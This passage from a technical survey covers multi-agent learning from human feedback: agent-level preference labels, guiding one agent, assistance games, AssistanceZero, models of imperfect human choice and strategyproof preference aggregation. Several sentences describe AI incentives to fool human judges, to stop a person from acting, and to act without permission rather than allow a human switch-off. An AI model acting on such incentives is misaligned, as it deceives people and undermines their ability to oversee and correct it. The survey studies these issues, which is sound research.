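Kou and colleagues instead add a label for each agent that compares its play in the two recordings. In their three-agent example, the team does better in the first recording but agent 3 plays better in the second, so a learner with only the team's label would push agent 3 away from its better play. Their method uses the labels to decide how heavily each agent should copy or avoid what it did. It improved results on StarCraft datasets with such contradictions between team and agent labels, and in some battles it beat a method that had the true rewards.

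*DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) compares agents within a recording as well as whole recordings. A language model supplies the labels, and the paper reports significant improvements over its baselines in StarCraft battles with sparse rewards. According to Kou and colleagues, GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every step, which amounts to $2T \times N(N-1)/2$ comparisons for a pair of recordings with $T$ steps each and $N$ agents. With five agents and 50 steps, DPM needs 1,000 comparisons between agents, while Kou and colleagues need five labels. A person could hardly supply that many comparisons, though the step-by-step labels also help assign credit over time.

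Ranking agents against each other assumes that their contributions can be compared on one scale. That is reasonable for five identical soldiers but not for a goalkeeper and a striker. When one cook stands still to let another pass with the soup, standing still may be the best available move, but a judge ranking the two at that step will probably put the cook carrying the soup first.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, use a cheaper form of agent-level feedback. Five unmanned boats defend an island from five faster attackers, which simply head straight for it. After an episode, an evaluator marks each defending boat as good or poor. The learner then applies Bradley-Terry to boats instead of recordings:

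$$\Pr(\text{boat } i \text{ is preferred to boat } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\hat r_i-\hat r_j]\big)},$$

for every good boat $i$ and poor boat $j$. Five marks, three good and two poor, give six comparisons. The fitted score $\hat r_i$ depends on boat $i$'s course and on the courses of the others, and the program adds it to the original reward at the end of the episode.

Kim and colleagues sort the feedback into three types. *Intra-agent* feedback concerns one boat's behaviour, such as staying inside a circle. *Inter-agent* feedback concerns how boats affect each other, such as crossing paths dangerously. The third type, which the paper calls *intra-team* in one place and *inter-team* in another, concerns how boats divide the work, such as sending one defender to each attacker. The types help evaluators organise what they see but don't change the learning.

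They compared this with team-level labels and then used the agent-level model to retrain the boats. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted a preference, and then the results before and after retraining.

| | Stay in circle | Don't cross paths | One defender per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, team-level labels | 99.9% | 80.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy, agent-level labels | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
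| Island defended, before → after | 85.3% → 84.7% | 85.3% → 89.5% | 85.3% → 88.7% |
| Preference satisfied, before → after | 67.7% → 72.4% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 51.6% → 59.9% |

Naming the boat made no difference for the rule about a boat's own position but helped a lot with the other two. The effect on behaviour was smaller. After retraining, the boats still failed the path-crossing criterion more than half the time, and weighting the feedback much more heavily reduced successful defence to zero. Kim and colleagues didn't retrain any boats on the team-level model, so the study doesn't show that naming agents leads to better behaviour than judging the team.

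The evaluator was a script that ChatGPT wrote to apply fixed criteria, and the same script measured success afterward. With 10% of its labels deliberately flipped, accuracy was still at least 91% on all three criteria. But random flips are easier to tolerate than a person's consistent mistake about which of two boats should have given way.

Comparisons between boats also have a gap, the reverse of the one in the opening example. If all five boats do well, or all five do badly, there are no pairs to compare and the learner gets no feedback. The formula also uses only differences within an episode, so any amount that every boat receives cancels out. A fitted reward that also gave all five boats 10 points for abandoning the island would predict the labels equally well. Here, the original reward provides some protection against this. Where no such reward exists, comparisons between recordings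 have to supply the missing information, which is a good reason to collect both kinds, as DPM does.

### Guiding one agent

A designer can also avoid dividing the credit by choosing one agent in advance and sending all the guidance to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study when this is enough to steer the rest of the team in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They draw the game as a causal diagram whose nodes are decisions, chance events and payoffs. From this they derive a second graph, with an arrow from one decision to another if the agent making the second must know the policy behind the first to choose well.

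In the small kitchen, arrows run both ways between the two cooks because each needs to know what the other will do, so neither can choose first. If the guidance settles A's choice, only the arrow from A to B remains, and B can work out its best reply.

The guidance aims to raise the probability of a target outcome $u^*$, which combines success at the task with a second goal. Write $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ for the guidance and $\mathrm{do}(\sigma_{\text{pre}})$ for imposing it on the chosen agent. Its causal effect is

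$$\Pr\big(U = u^* \mid \mathrm{do}(\sigma_{\text{pre}})\big) - \Pr(U = u^*).$$

Suppose both cooks get 5 points whenever they split the jobs, and that without guidance they settle on either split equally often. The watcher wants A to fetch the dishes. Guidance that always sends A to the dishes raises the probability of that split from 0.5 to 1, a causal effect of 0.5. If the watcher can only give A a bonus for fetching dishes, the bonus has to exceed 5 points to guarantee that split. With a smaller bonus, A still does better by fetching onions whenever it expects B to fetch dishes.

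The tests used a navigation task and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Each setting had five runs, and the results appear as learning curves. Guiding one agent gave better task performance than LIIR and LAIES, two earlier methods that influence every agent. In the navigation task, agents that learned separately, with one of them guided, did about as well as an unguided value-decomposition method. Guiding all the agents worked about as well as guiding one on the main task, but the agents often missed the second goal.

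The guidance came from a reward the designers wrote, not from human feedback. In Hanabi, it measured how well the chosen agent followed "5 Save", a convention human players use to keep a partner from discarding a valuable card. The experiments therefore show that a signal to one agent can spread through a team, but they don't show whether a person watching would know what signal to send.

The method assumes that the diagram is complete and that the second goal doesn't conflict with the task. The designers fixed the agent beforehand instead of using the diagram to select it, and left a method for choosing one to future work.

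The choice of agent matters because guiding one agent changes how the others act only if they have a reason to respond. In the stag hunt, a hunter who reliably goes to the forest gives the other a reason to follow. In the opening example, the agents' contributions add up, so neither agent's best action depends on the other's. If the fitted reward gives agent 2 nothing for acting well, guiding agent 1 still leaves agent 2 indifferent between acting well and not.

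## People as players in the game

A person can also be the agent that the rest of a team responds to. Someone who walks into a kitchen and starts chopping onions gives the machine beside them evidence about what they want to eat, without having to compare recordings or type a comment. This feedback is an action in the game, so it can raise or lower reward like any other action, and the person can choose it partly for what the machine will learn from it.

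### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a Markov game between a person $h$ and a machine $m$ who share one reward function. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour.) Later work calls the model an assistance game. It consists of

$$G = (S,\; A_h,\; A_m,\; P,\; \Theta,\; R,\; P_0,\; \gamma).$$

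The new elements are $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters, and $P_0$, a probability distribution over the starting state and the true parameter $\theta$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the person sees $\theta$. At each step they act at the same time, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward, $R(s, a_h, a_m; \theta)$. Because they share this reward, the machine gains from learning what the person wants and the person gains from showing it, without a separate bonus for either.

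If the person follows a fixed policy $\pi_h$ that the machine knows, every action updates the machine's belief $b$ about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \;\propto\; b_t(\theta)\,\pi_h(a_{h,t} \mid s_t, \theta).$$

The machine then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit Rohin Shah and colleagues with showing that the two problems are equivalent.

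Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a related result for the case where the person's policy isn't fixed in advance. The result uses an imaginary coordinator who can't see $\theta$. The coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible $\theta$. The coordinator's problem is also a POMDP, with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, and its solution is the best pair of policies, which needs to depend only on the current state and the machine's belief. In most games with private information, the coordinator would have to keep track of everything each player had seen.

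The number of rules is still a problem. With three actions and eleven possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator has $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. Its method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational.

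### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the model with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, and the machine initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person moves first and makes either two paperclips, one paperclip and one staple, or two staples. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples, and the game ends.

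A person working alone would make two clips if $\theta$ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. Making one of each is optimal only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, when all three options are worth 1.

Suppose the machine expects the person to act this way. Rewards are linear in $\theta$, so the machine's best choice depends only on the average of $\theta$ under its belief. If the person makes two clips, that average is 0.75, and making 90 clips has an expected reward of 67.5 points, more than the 50 points from making 50 of each. If the person makes one of each, the average is 0.5, and making 50 of each is best. A person who anticipates these responses faces the following totals.

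| Person makes | Value of the person's items | Machine's response | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clips | $2\theta$ | 90 clips | $92\theta$ |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | $2(1-\theta)$ | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |

Two clips are better than one of each if $92\theta > 51$, which means $\theta > 51/92 \approx 0.554$. Two staples are better if $92(1-\theta) > 51$, which means $\theta < 41/92 \approx 0.446$. Between these thresholds, the person should make one of each. After two clips, the average $\theta$ is about 0.78, so 90 clips are an even better choice for the machine than before. The machine therefore has no reason to change its responses, and the two policies are an equilibrium.

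Slides by Stuart Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), use $\theta = 0.49$. Working alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. In the game, the machine would respond to that choice by making 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 points on their own move, but the machine's output is worth 50 rather than 45.9.

A person would almost never have a reason to make the middle choice, one of each item, outside the game, but inside it they do so for about 11% of the possible values of $\theta$. The machine can then infer from this choice that they value the two items about equally.

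This extra message adds little here. Averaged over $\theta$, the total is 69 if the person acts as if alone and the machine responds, and 69.27 at the equilibrium. It would be 69.28 if the machine could read $\theta$ directly. Most of the value comes from the machine responding at all, since the average would fall to 51.5 if the machine always made 50 of each.

### Knowing the goal, planning and sharing a code

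The example assumes that the person knows $\theta$, can work out how the machine will respond, and plays the same equilibrium as the machine, but each of these assumptions can fail.

People often find out what they like by trying things. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a machine that helps a person who doesn't know the reward function at first and has to learn it from the rewards they receive. They note that inferring preferences from choices can fail in such cases. Suppose a new customer orders onion soup only because it comes first on the menu. If a machine treats that order as a settled preference and places all later orders, the customer might never try the tomato soup.

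Planning matters when a demonstration has to cover more than one situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid before the robot takes over from a random starting point. A demonstrator who only collected reward went to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who planned for the robot's inference also visited the other good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the planned demonstrations led to clearly better results. No people took part in that study, but the experiments of Ho and colleagues with virtual dogs suggest that people are inclined to teach. They don't suggest that people would calculate a threshold of 51/92. In the office example, the person with $\theta = 0.49$ loses little by failing to plan and would end up with 46.9 instead of 51.

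The total can fall much more when the person and the machine follow different equilibria. The office game has a second equilibrium that reverses the code, so the machine responds to two staples with 90 clips and to two clips with 90 staples. A person who loves clips should then make two staples, for a total of $2(1-\theta) + 90\theta$, and the machine correctly reads staples as a request for clips. If $\theta = 0.9$, the total is 81.2, close to the 82.8 of the ordinary code. But if the person follows the ordinary code and the machine follows the reversed one, the person makes two clips, the machine makes 90 staples, and the total is 10.8.

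Nobody would expect the reversed code for office supplies, but it is harder to guess what a pause, a half-finished wall or a moved pan should mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work and acknowledge that a designer can't program the person to follow one half of a plan.

### Assistance compared with reward learning

When a system learns rewards from comparisons, people usually give feedback first, and the system then acts on the fitted rewards. In an assistance game, the machine learns and acts throughout, so it can weigh the value of asking a question against the value of continuing the task.

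Suppose a person wants either onion or tomato soup, with equal probability. The right soup earns 10 points, the wrong soup earns none, and each question deducts 1 point. If a machine's learning stage ended before it learned which soup the person wants, it has to guess, and earns 5 points on average. An assistant that asks earns 9. It can also boil the water first, since both soups need it, and if the person then picks up an onion, it may not have to ask. The assistant has no advantage over the machine if the earlier feedback already covered the choice of soup.

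Laidlaw and colleagues see another advantage in basing an assistant's reward on the true $\theta$. A system trained on approval can gain by fooling the people who judge it, whereas an assistant earns no reward for creating a false impression. This protects people only as far as the assistant's model of them is right, because the assistant never observes $\theta$ and has to infer it from what they do.

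### AssistanceZero

Early studies of assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues designed a game with more than $10^{400}$. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the plan. Both players get 1 point for every block that either places or removes correctly, and lose 1 for every mistake.

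PPO, a standard algorithm that learns directly from rewards, barely helped. The shared reward also reflects the blocks the person places, so it is a noisy signal about the assistant's own choices. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong and lose points, so it learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

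Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Training repeats three steps:

1. The network takes the history of play as input and predicts the block at each position of the finished house, the person's next action, the points still to come, and which actions look promising for the assistant.
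2. A tree search simulates sequences of actions, using the predicted house to calculate rewards and the predicted human actions to calculate what happens next.
3. The network's predictions are corrected toward the actual house, the person's actual moves and the points collected, and its choice of actions toward the results of the search.

This table shows the results with a simulated person trained to imitate human play, on houses that the assistants had never seen.

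| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well without search at test time, so its advantage comes from what the network learned rather than from extra computation during play.

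The assistant learns a best response to a fixed model of the person instead of solving for an equilibrium. This approach assumes that real people act like the model, rather than assuming a shared code. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models against 18 recorded sessions by five people. The loss in this table measures how badly a model predicted the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

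| Model of the person | Loss | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained for reward | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero, trained for reward | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitation model typically gave a probability of about 15% to the action a person took. The PPO model did worse than choosing at random among all 20,000 or so actions, which would give a loss of 9.9. The imitation model alone built too slowly, because small errors add up over a session. A model combining imitation with planning built at close to the pace of real people, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

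They then tested the assistant with people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several remarked that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

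The study is good evidence that an assistant trained on simulated people can help real ones. It is weaker evidence about how the methods compare, because the imitator had only the nine sessions with a human helper to learn from, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an assistant trained on human comparisons. The participants also had a definite plan to follow, so the study can't show what happens when people don't yet know what they want.

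### People who choose imperfectly

The PPO model in the last table approximates an older idea about imperfect choice, *quantal response*. A person who follows it chooses better actions more often, but not always. In a Markov game, agent $i$'s policy is

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i')\big)},$$

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[R_i(s,a) + \gamma V_i^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

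When $\beta_i = 0$, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta_i$ grows, it approaches a best response. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same curve to recordings, but here the value of an action depends on the other agents, who may also make mistakes. If every agent's policy satisfies the formula given the others' policies, the joint policy is a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Horwitz and colleagues point out that Nash learning from human feedback also converges to an equilibrium of this type, because the penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps the choice probabilistic.

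Mistakes can remove an equilibrium. In the stag hunt (4 each for a stag, 3 for a hare), perfectly rational hunters can both settle on the forest. Now let both hunters have $\beta = 1$. If each goes to the forest with probability $p$, then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(4p-3)\big)}.$$

The only solution is $p \approx 0.06$. Even a hunter certain of company would go to the forest only 73% of the time, which is too unreliable for the other hunter to count on. An equilibrium in which both usually hunt the stag reappears only if $\beta$ is above about 3.6, when a hunter certain of company goes to the forest 97% of the time.

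Suppose a machine replaces one hunter and always goes to the forest, and the remaining person knows this. The person then follows 73% of the time. A machine that maximised its own reward would choose the field, because the forest brings it only $0.73 \times 4 = 2.92$ on average. An assistant that maximised the *person's* reward would go to the forest, because the person then gets 3.73 on average, compared with 2.86 if the machine goes to the field.

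How error-prone the machine assumes the person to be also determines how much the person's choices affect what it does. Suppose the office machine models the person as choosing by quantal response among two clips, one of each and two staples, based on their value. If it sets $\beta$ below about 0.34, even a choice of two clips doesn't raise its average $\theta$ above 5/9, the point at which 90 clips become better than 50 of each. It therefore makes 50 of each whatever the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in their grid experiment that demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed a moderate level of noise. A robot that assumed none couldn't distinguish reward functions with the same best route.

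The same problem affects a machine's willingness to let people stop it. Russell's slides state a theorem that a machine has an incentive to let a person switch it off if it is uncertain about that person's preferences. Suppose an action is worth 10 points with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once brings 4 on average. Waiting for a person who approves only good actions brings 7. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting brings $7 - 10e$, which is less than 4 once $e$ exceeds 0.3. The machine then does better by acting without permission, so its incentive to defer depends on how reliable it thinks people are.

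### Risk aversion and equilibria that algorithms can find

Quantal response can make equilibria easier to compute. In the stag hunt, a small change in one hunter's probability of hunting stag changes the other's by at most $\beta$ times as much. If $\beta$ is below 1, repeated adjustments shrink and the hunters settle on the only equilibrium. If all the rewards were ten times larger, $\beta$ would have to be below 0.1 to guarantee this.

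Eric Mazumdar and colleagues combined quantal response with risk aversion in 2025 and obtained a more general result. One way to measure risk aversion replaces the average of an uncertain reward $X$ with

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa X}\big],$$

where a larger $\kappa$ gives bad outcomes more weight. With $\kappa = 1$, a 90% chance of company in the forest is worth 2.15 instead of the average 3.6. A hunter then prefers the field unless company is at least 97% certain, up from 75%.

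This is equivalent to giving each agent an imaginary opponent who can make the others' play look worse, but is penalised for departing from what they really do. In the enlarged game, simple learning rules that would otherwise reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium can lead to an equilibrium in which the agents randomise independently. Mazumdar and colleagues showed that this works in any Markov game with a fixed number of steps if the agents are noisy and risk-averse enough.

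The algorithm finds an equilibrium of a changed game, not a Nash equilibrium of the original one. That is an advantage if people are cautious and noisy in this way, and Horwitz and colleagues cite the work as evidence that natural learners behave similarly. For a team of programmed agents, it may mean accepting a safer outcome with a lower payoff, such as hunting hares in the stag hunt game.

### Prospect theory

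Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory departs further from expected reward. People judge an outcome by its difference $x$ from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

They also distort probabilities. A probability $p$ gets the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}},$$

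with $c = 0.61$ for gains and $c = 0.69$ for losses. A 1% chance of a gain counts as 5.5%. An even bet to win or lose 10 points has an average of zero, but its value under the theory is about −4.6, so most people would refuse it.

Distorting probabilities can eliminate a game's Nash equilibria. Agents who maximise expected reward are willing to randomise between two equally good actions. Under prospect theory, a player can value the mixture less than either action alone, and so sticks to one of them. If the game has no equilibrium without randomising, it then has no equilibrium at all. A thesis by Phillip Leclerc avoids this problem by treating a mixture as one player's uncertainty about what another will do. An equilibrium in such beliefs always exists for suitable reference points.

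In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) used these formulas and parameters to simulate people playing against learning machines. Their "AI" agent used Q-learning on ordinary rewards. A "learning human" also used Q-learning but chose according to prospect theory. An "aware human" knew the payoffs and picked the action that would be best if the opponent then gave its best reply. The reference point followed the agent's own recent rewards, the values the agent expected, or its opponent's recent rewards. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, and the agents remembered either nothing or the last two rounds.

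| Game | Where play ended | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mutual defection, with two exceptions involving learning humans | Aware humans did slightly better than learners |
| Matching pennies | Near even mixing at first, up to 40 percentage points away with memory | Learning humans beat the AI without memory; about even with it |
| Stag hunt | Mostly the stag, but two AI agents chose hares without memory and mixed evenly with it | Pairs that reached the stag |
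| Battle of the sexes | Mostly one of the two coordinated outcomes without memory, more mixing with it | Aware humans got their preferred outcome against learners; learning humans never came out ahead of another type |
| Chicken | Mostly one side yielding without memory, more mixing with it | Aware humans against learners; no clear edge for the AI over learning humans |

The battle of the sexes has the same payoffs as the small kitchen, with one player's actions relabelled. Two aware humans each insisted on the job they preferred, so neither ever earned anything. In chicken, where both players lose 10 if neither yields, two aware humans crashed in every round.

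These results provide little evidence about prospect theory. An aware human treats its opponent's reply as certain, so probability weights have no effect, and any agent that preferred more reward to less would make the same choices. The aware human wins against learners because it never gives way. A person who knew the game but also watched the opponent would presumably stop crashing.

The learning humans are a better test. In the battle of the sexes, some of them conceded the preferred outcome to the opponent but still played the hopeless action about 10% of the time. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, which makes the difference between two rewards seem small when both are far above the reference point. The program may have added to the effect, because it chooses almost at random between actions whose values differ by less than 0.1.

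They also tested two games chosen because prospect theory is supposed to disrupt their equilibria. In one, based on an example by Vincent Crawford, every pair of agents settled on fixed actions, which Waldner and colleagues take as confirmation that no equilibrium in mixtures remains. But with the payoffs printed in the paper, the first player's first action is always better than its second, so ordinary theory also predicts fixed actions. That would explain why two AI agents settled on them too. In the other, Ochs' game, prospect theory changed nearly half of the learning humans' choices under two of the reference points, far more than in any other case. Play ended in several mixtures, none of them exactly at the predicted equilibrium in beliefs.

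Waldner and colleagues conclude that it isn't clear how these preferences affect who wins, and they don't present the model as a prediction of human behaviour. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether prospect theory describes people in repeated games better than quantal response does.

### When people adapt to the machine

All of these models give the person a fixed rule of behaviour, even if the rule includes mistakes. Real players also respond to what the machine does, so a model fitted to their behaviour can fail as soon as the machine acts on it.

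Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a robot that they knew would cooperate until they defected and then defect forever. The researchers varied the probability of another round, which determines whether cooperating is worthwhile. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting alone. With these payoffs and a 0.9 probability of another round, always cooperating earns an expected total of 30 and always defecting earns 14, so a person who understands the robot should cooperate.

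Suppose the designer records this cooperative play, treats it as fixed, and trains a new robot on it. The best response to someone who always cooperates is to defect, for an expected total of 50. If the person stops cooperating after the first defection, the new robot gets 14, less than half of what the original robot earned. The recordings were accurate, but they showed how people respond to a robot that punishes defection.

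How much people adapt depends on the task. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one imitation model on people building alone and another on people building with a human helper. On assisted play, the first model had a loss of 2.15 and the second 2.06, so people's moves changed only a little when they had help. But five people in a handful of sessions had little time to develop new habits, such as leaving the roof to the assistant or breaking a block on purpose as a signal.

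A designer can refit the model of the person after each change to the machine and then retrain the machine. In the office example, this process settles quickly. The machine first learns to respond to people who act as if alone. People then start to use the middle choice, and the machine's responses are still the best. Other games can cycle, for the same reason that two learning agents can, and every round of refitting needs new data from people. The assistance game also treats $\theta$ as constant, so it cannot represent an assistant that changes what a person wants.

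In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated games in which the person sees a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the person's actions. They measure *assistance regret*, which is how much less the two earn than they would with the best pair of policies. Ordinary regret holds the other player's moves fixed, so it can miss losses that the players could avoid only by changing together. For example, two hunters who share their rewards and always go to the field have no ordinary regret, because neither gains by switching alone. But together they earn 6 a day when the best pair of policies would earn 8, so their assistance regret grows by 2 a day.

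## Several people who disagree or misreport

In an assistance game, the machine only has to work out what one person wants. With several people, it may also have to decide how much each person's wishes count and whether to believe what they report. The difficulty depends on whether everyone judges the same plan, as the owners of a restaurant might judge a plan for its kitchen, or each person speaks for one agent, as when two firms each instruct their own delivery robot. Some labels in a dataset may also be false because someone was careless or wanted to do damage.

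### One plan for people who want different things

If the owners want the same thing and differ only in their mistakes, the learner can pool their comparisons and fit one reward, but pooling loses information if they want different things. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options. Half the people value options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every comparison in the pooled data comes out at 50%, so a single fitted reward gives no reason to choose B, even though B is the only option that everyone values above 0.

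Zhong and colleagues instead fit a reward for each person (or each group with shared preferences) and combine the results with a *welfare function*. If $V_m(\pi)$ is person $m$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$, the planner can maximise the sum of these values (utilitarian welfare), their product (Nash welfare) or the value for the worst-off person (egalitarian welfare).

The three functions can each select a different option. Suppose two owners, Ana and Ben, value three kitchen plans as follows. Bold marks each function's choice.

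| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Mixed | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| Careful | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

Choosing between the functions is a moral decision, but the results also depend on how the learner measures each person's rewards. Fitted rewards come in units of the labeller's noise, so if Ben answered three times as consistently, his numbers would triple. The sums would become 13, 15 and 16, and the careful plan would win. The worst-off values would become 3, 6 and 4, and the mixed plan would win. The mixed plan would still have the highest product, because all three products would triple.

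A different weakness of the product is that it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every value in the table doesn't change the other two choices, but the products become 220, 208 and 196, so the fast plan wins. This constant can't be learned from comparisons. Zhong and colleagues fix one in advance to keep all values positive, and point out that a different constant may lead to a different policy. They also describe a version that multiplies people's *gains* over what each would get without an agreement. If no agreement means a closed kitchen, the learner would get these gains from comparing each plan with a closed kitchen.

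Keeping people's rewards separate takes more data. To reduce the cost, Zhong and colleagues assume that everyone's reward combines the same $r$ underlying patterns in different proportions, where $r$ is much smaller than the number of features $d$. All the comparisons then help to find the patterns. With $M$ people and $n$ comparisons from each, the error in each person's fitted reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most proportional to

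$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Fitting each person separately would replace the large bracket with roughly $d$. With 1,000 features, three patterns, 1,000 people and $\delta = 0.05$, the bracket is about 80, compared with $d = 1{,}000$. But the theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so each person must still answer well over 1,000 questions before the guarantee applies.

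The planner then chooses the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards that still fit the data. Its loss of welfare is at most proportional to the same error for any of the three functions. Each person's comparisons must cover the best policy for the group, because the bound depends on the person with the poorest coverage.

In a simulation with 24 artificial people in three groups, this method lost less Nash welfare than fitting everyone separately, at every sample size up to 3,000 comparisons for the people who gave fewest. Pooling did badly even with plenty of data, and weighting each person equally didn't fix it, because one reward couldn't represent three groups with different preferences. Zhong and colleagues also cover cyclic preferences, by averaging people's preference probabilities instead of their rewards. Throughout, they assume the learner knows who gave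 each label and that nobody answers strategically.

### Lying to a shared planner

Adding up fitted rewards gives people a reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two people and two options, which could be two more kitchen plans. Ana cares only about speed and Ben only about tidiness. The balanced plan scores 0.5 on both, while the rushed plan scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on tidiness. If both answer honestly, the balanced plan has the higher total, 1 against 0.75, and Ana gets 0.5.

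Now suppose Ana answers as if she disliked tidiness as much as she likes speed. Her fitted value for the balanced plan falls to 0. That plan's total drops to 0.5, below the rushed plan's 0.75, so the planner switches to the rushed plan. Ana gets 0.75 and Ben gets nothing.

Maximising the worst-off person's reward doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If Ben gave equal weight to speed and tidiness, the balanced plan would be worth 0.5 to each owner, and Ana would get that by reporting honestly. If she lies, the balanced plan appears to be worth nothing to her, so the planner switches to the rushed plan to raise the lowest reported reward.

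A lie can also hurt the group far more than it helps the liar. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one person claims to care intensely about something that matters to nobody, such as the colour of the plates. Suppose ten people each get 1 point from one plan, and an eleventh gets 0.01 from a second plan that uses blue plates. If the eleventh person's answers make blue plates look worth 11 points, the planner chooses the second plan, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01.

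A learning method is *strategyproof* if honest answers serve each person at least as well as any lie, whatever the others report. A dictatorship qualifies because, if the planner always does what Ana wants, she has no reason to lie and nobody else can affect the outcome. A majority vote between two fixed options also qualifies. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, implies that any deterministic strategyproof method that can choose among three or more options is a dictatorship, unless something restricts people's preferences.

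Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to calculate how much welfare can be lost by making a method strategyproof. With $k$ people, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite dish worth 1 point, all value soup at 0.99, and value every other dish at 0. Serving one person's favourite gives a total of 1, while soup gives 9.9. Randomly choosing whose favourite to serve doesn't raise the total. More comparisons don't help either, because the loss doesn't come from errors in the fitted rewards. The bound describes the worst case, though, and people who want similar things would lose much less.

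One way around the theorem is to pay people so that lying is unprofitable, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. They instead restrict the choices the planner faces. Their method estimates each person's weight on each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. They assume that the planner can adjust each feature independently of the others.

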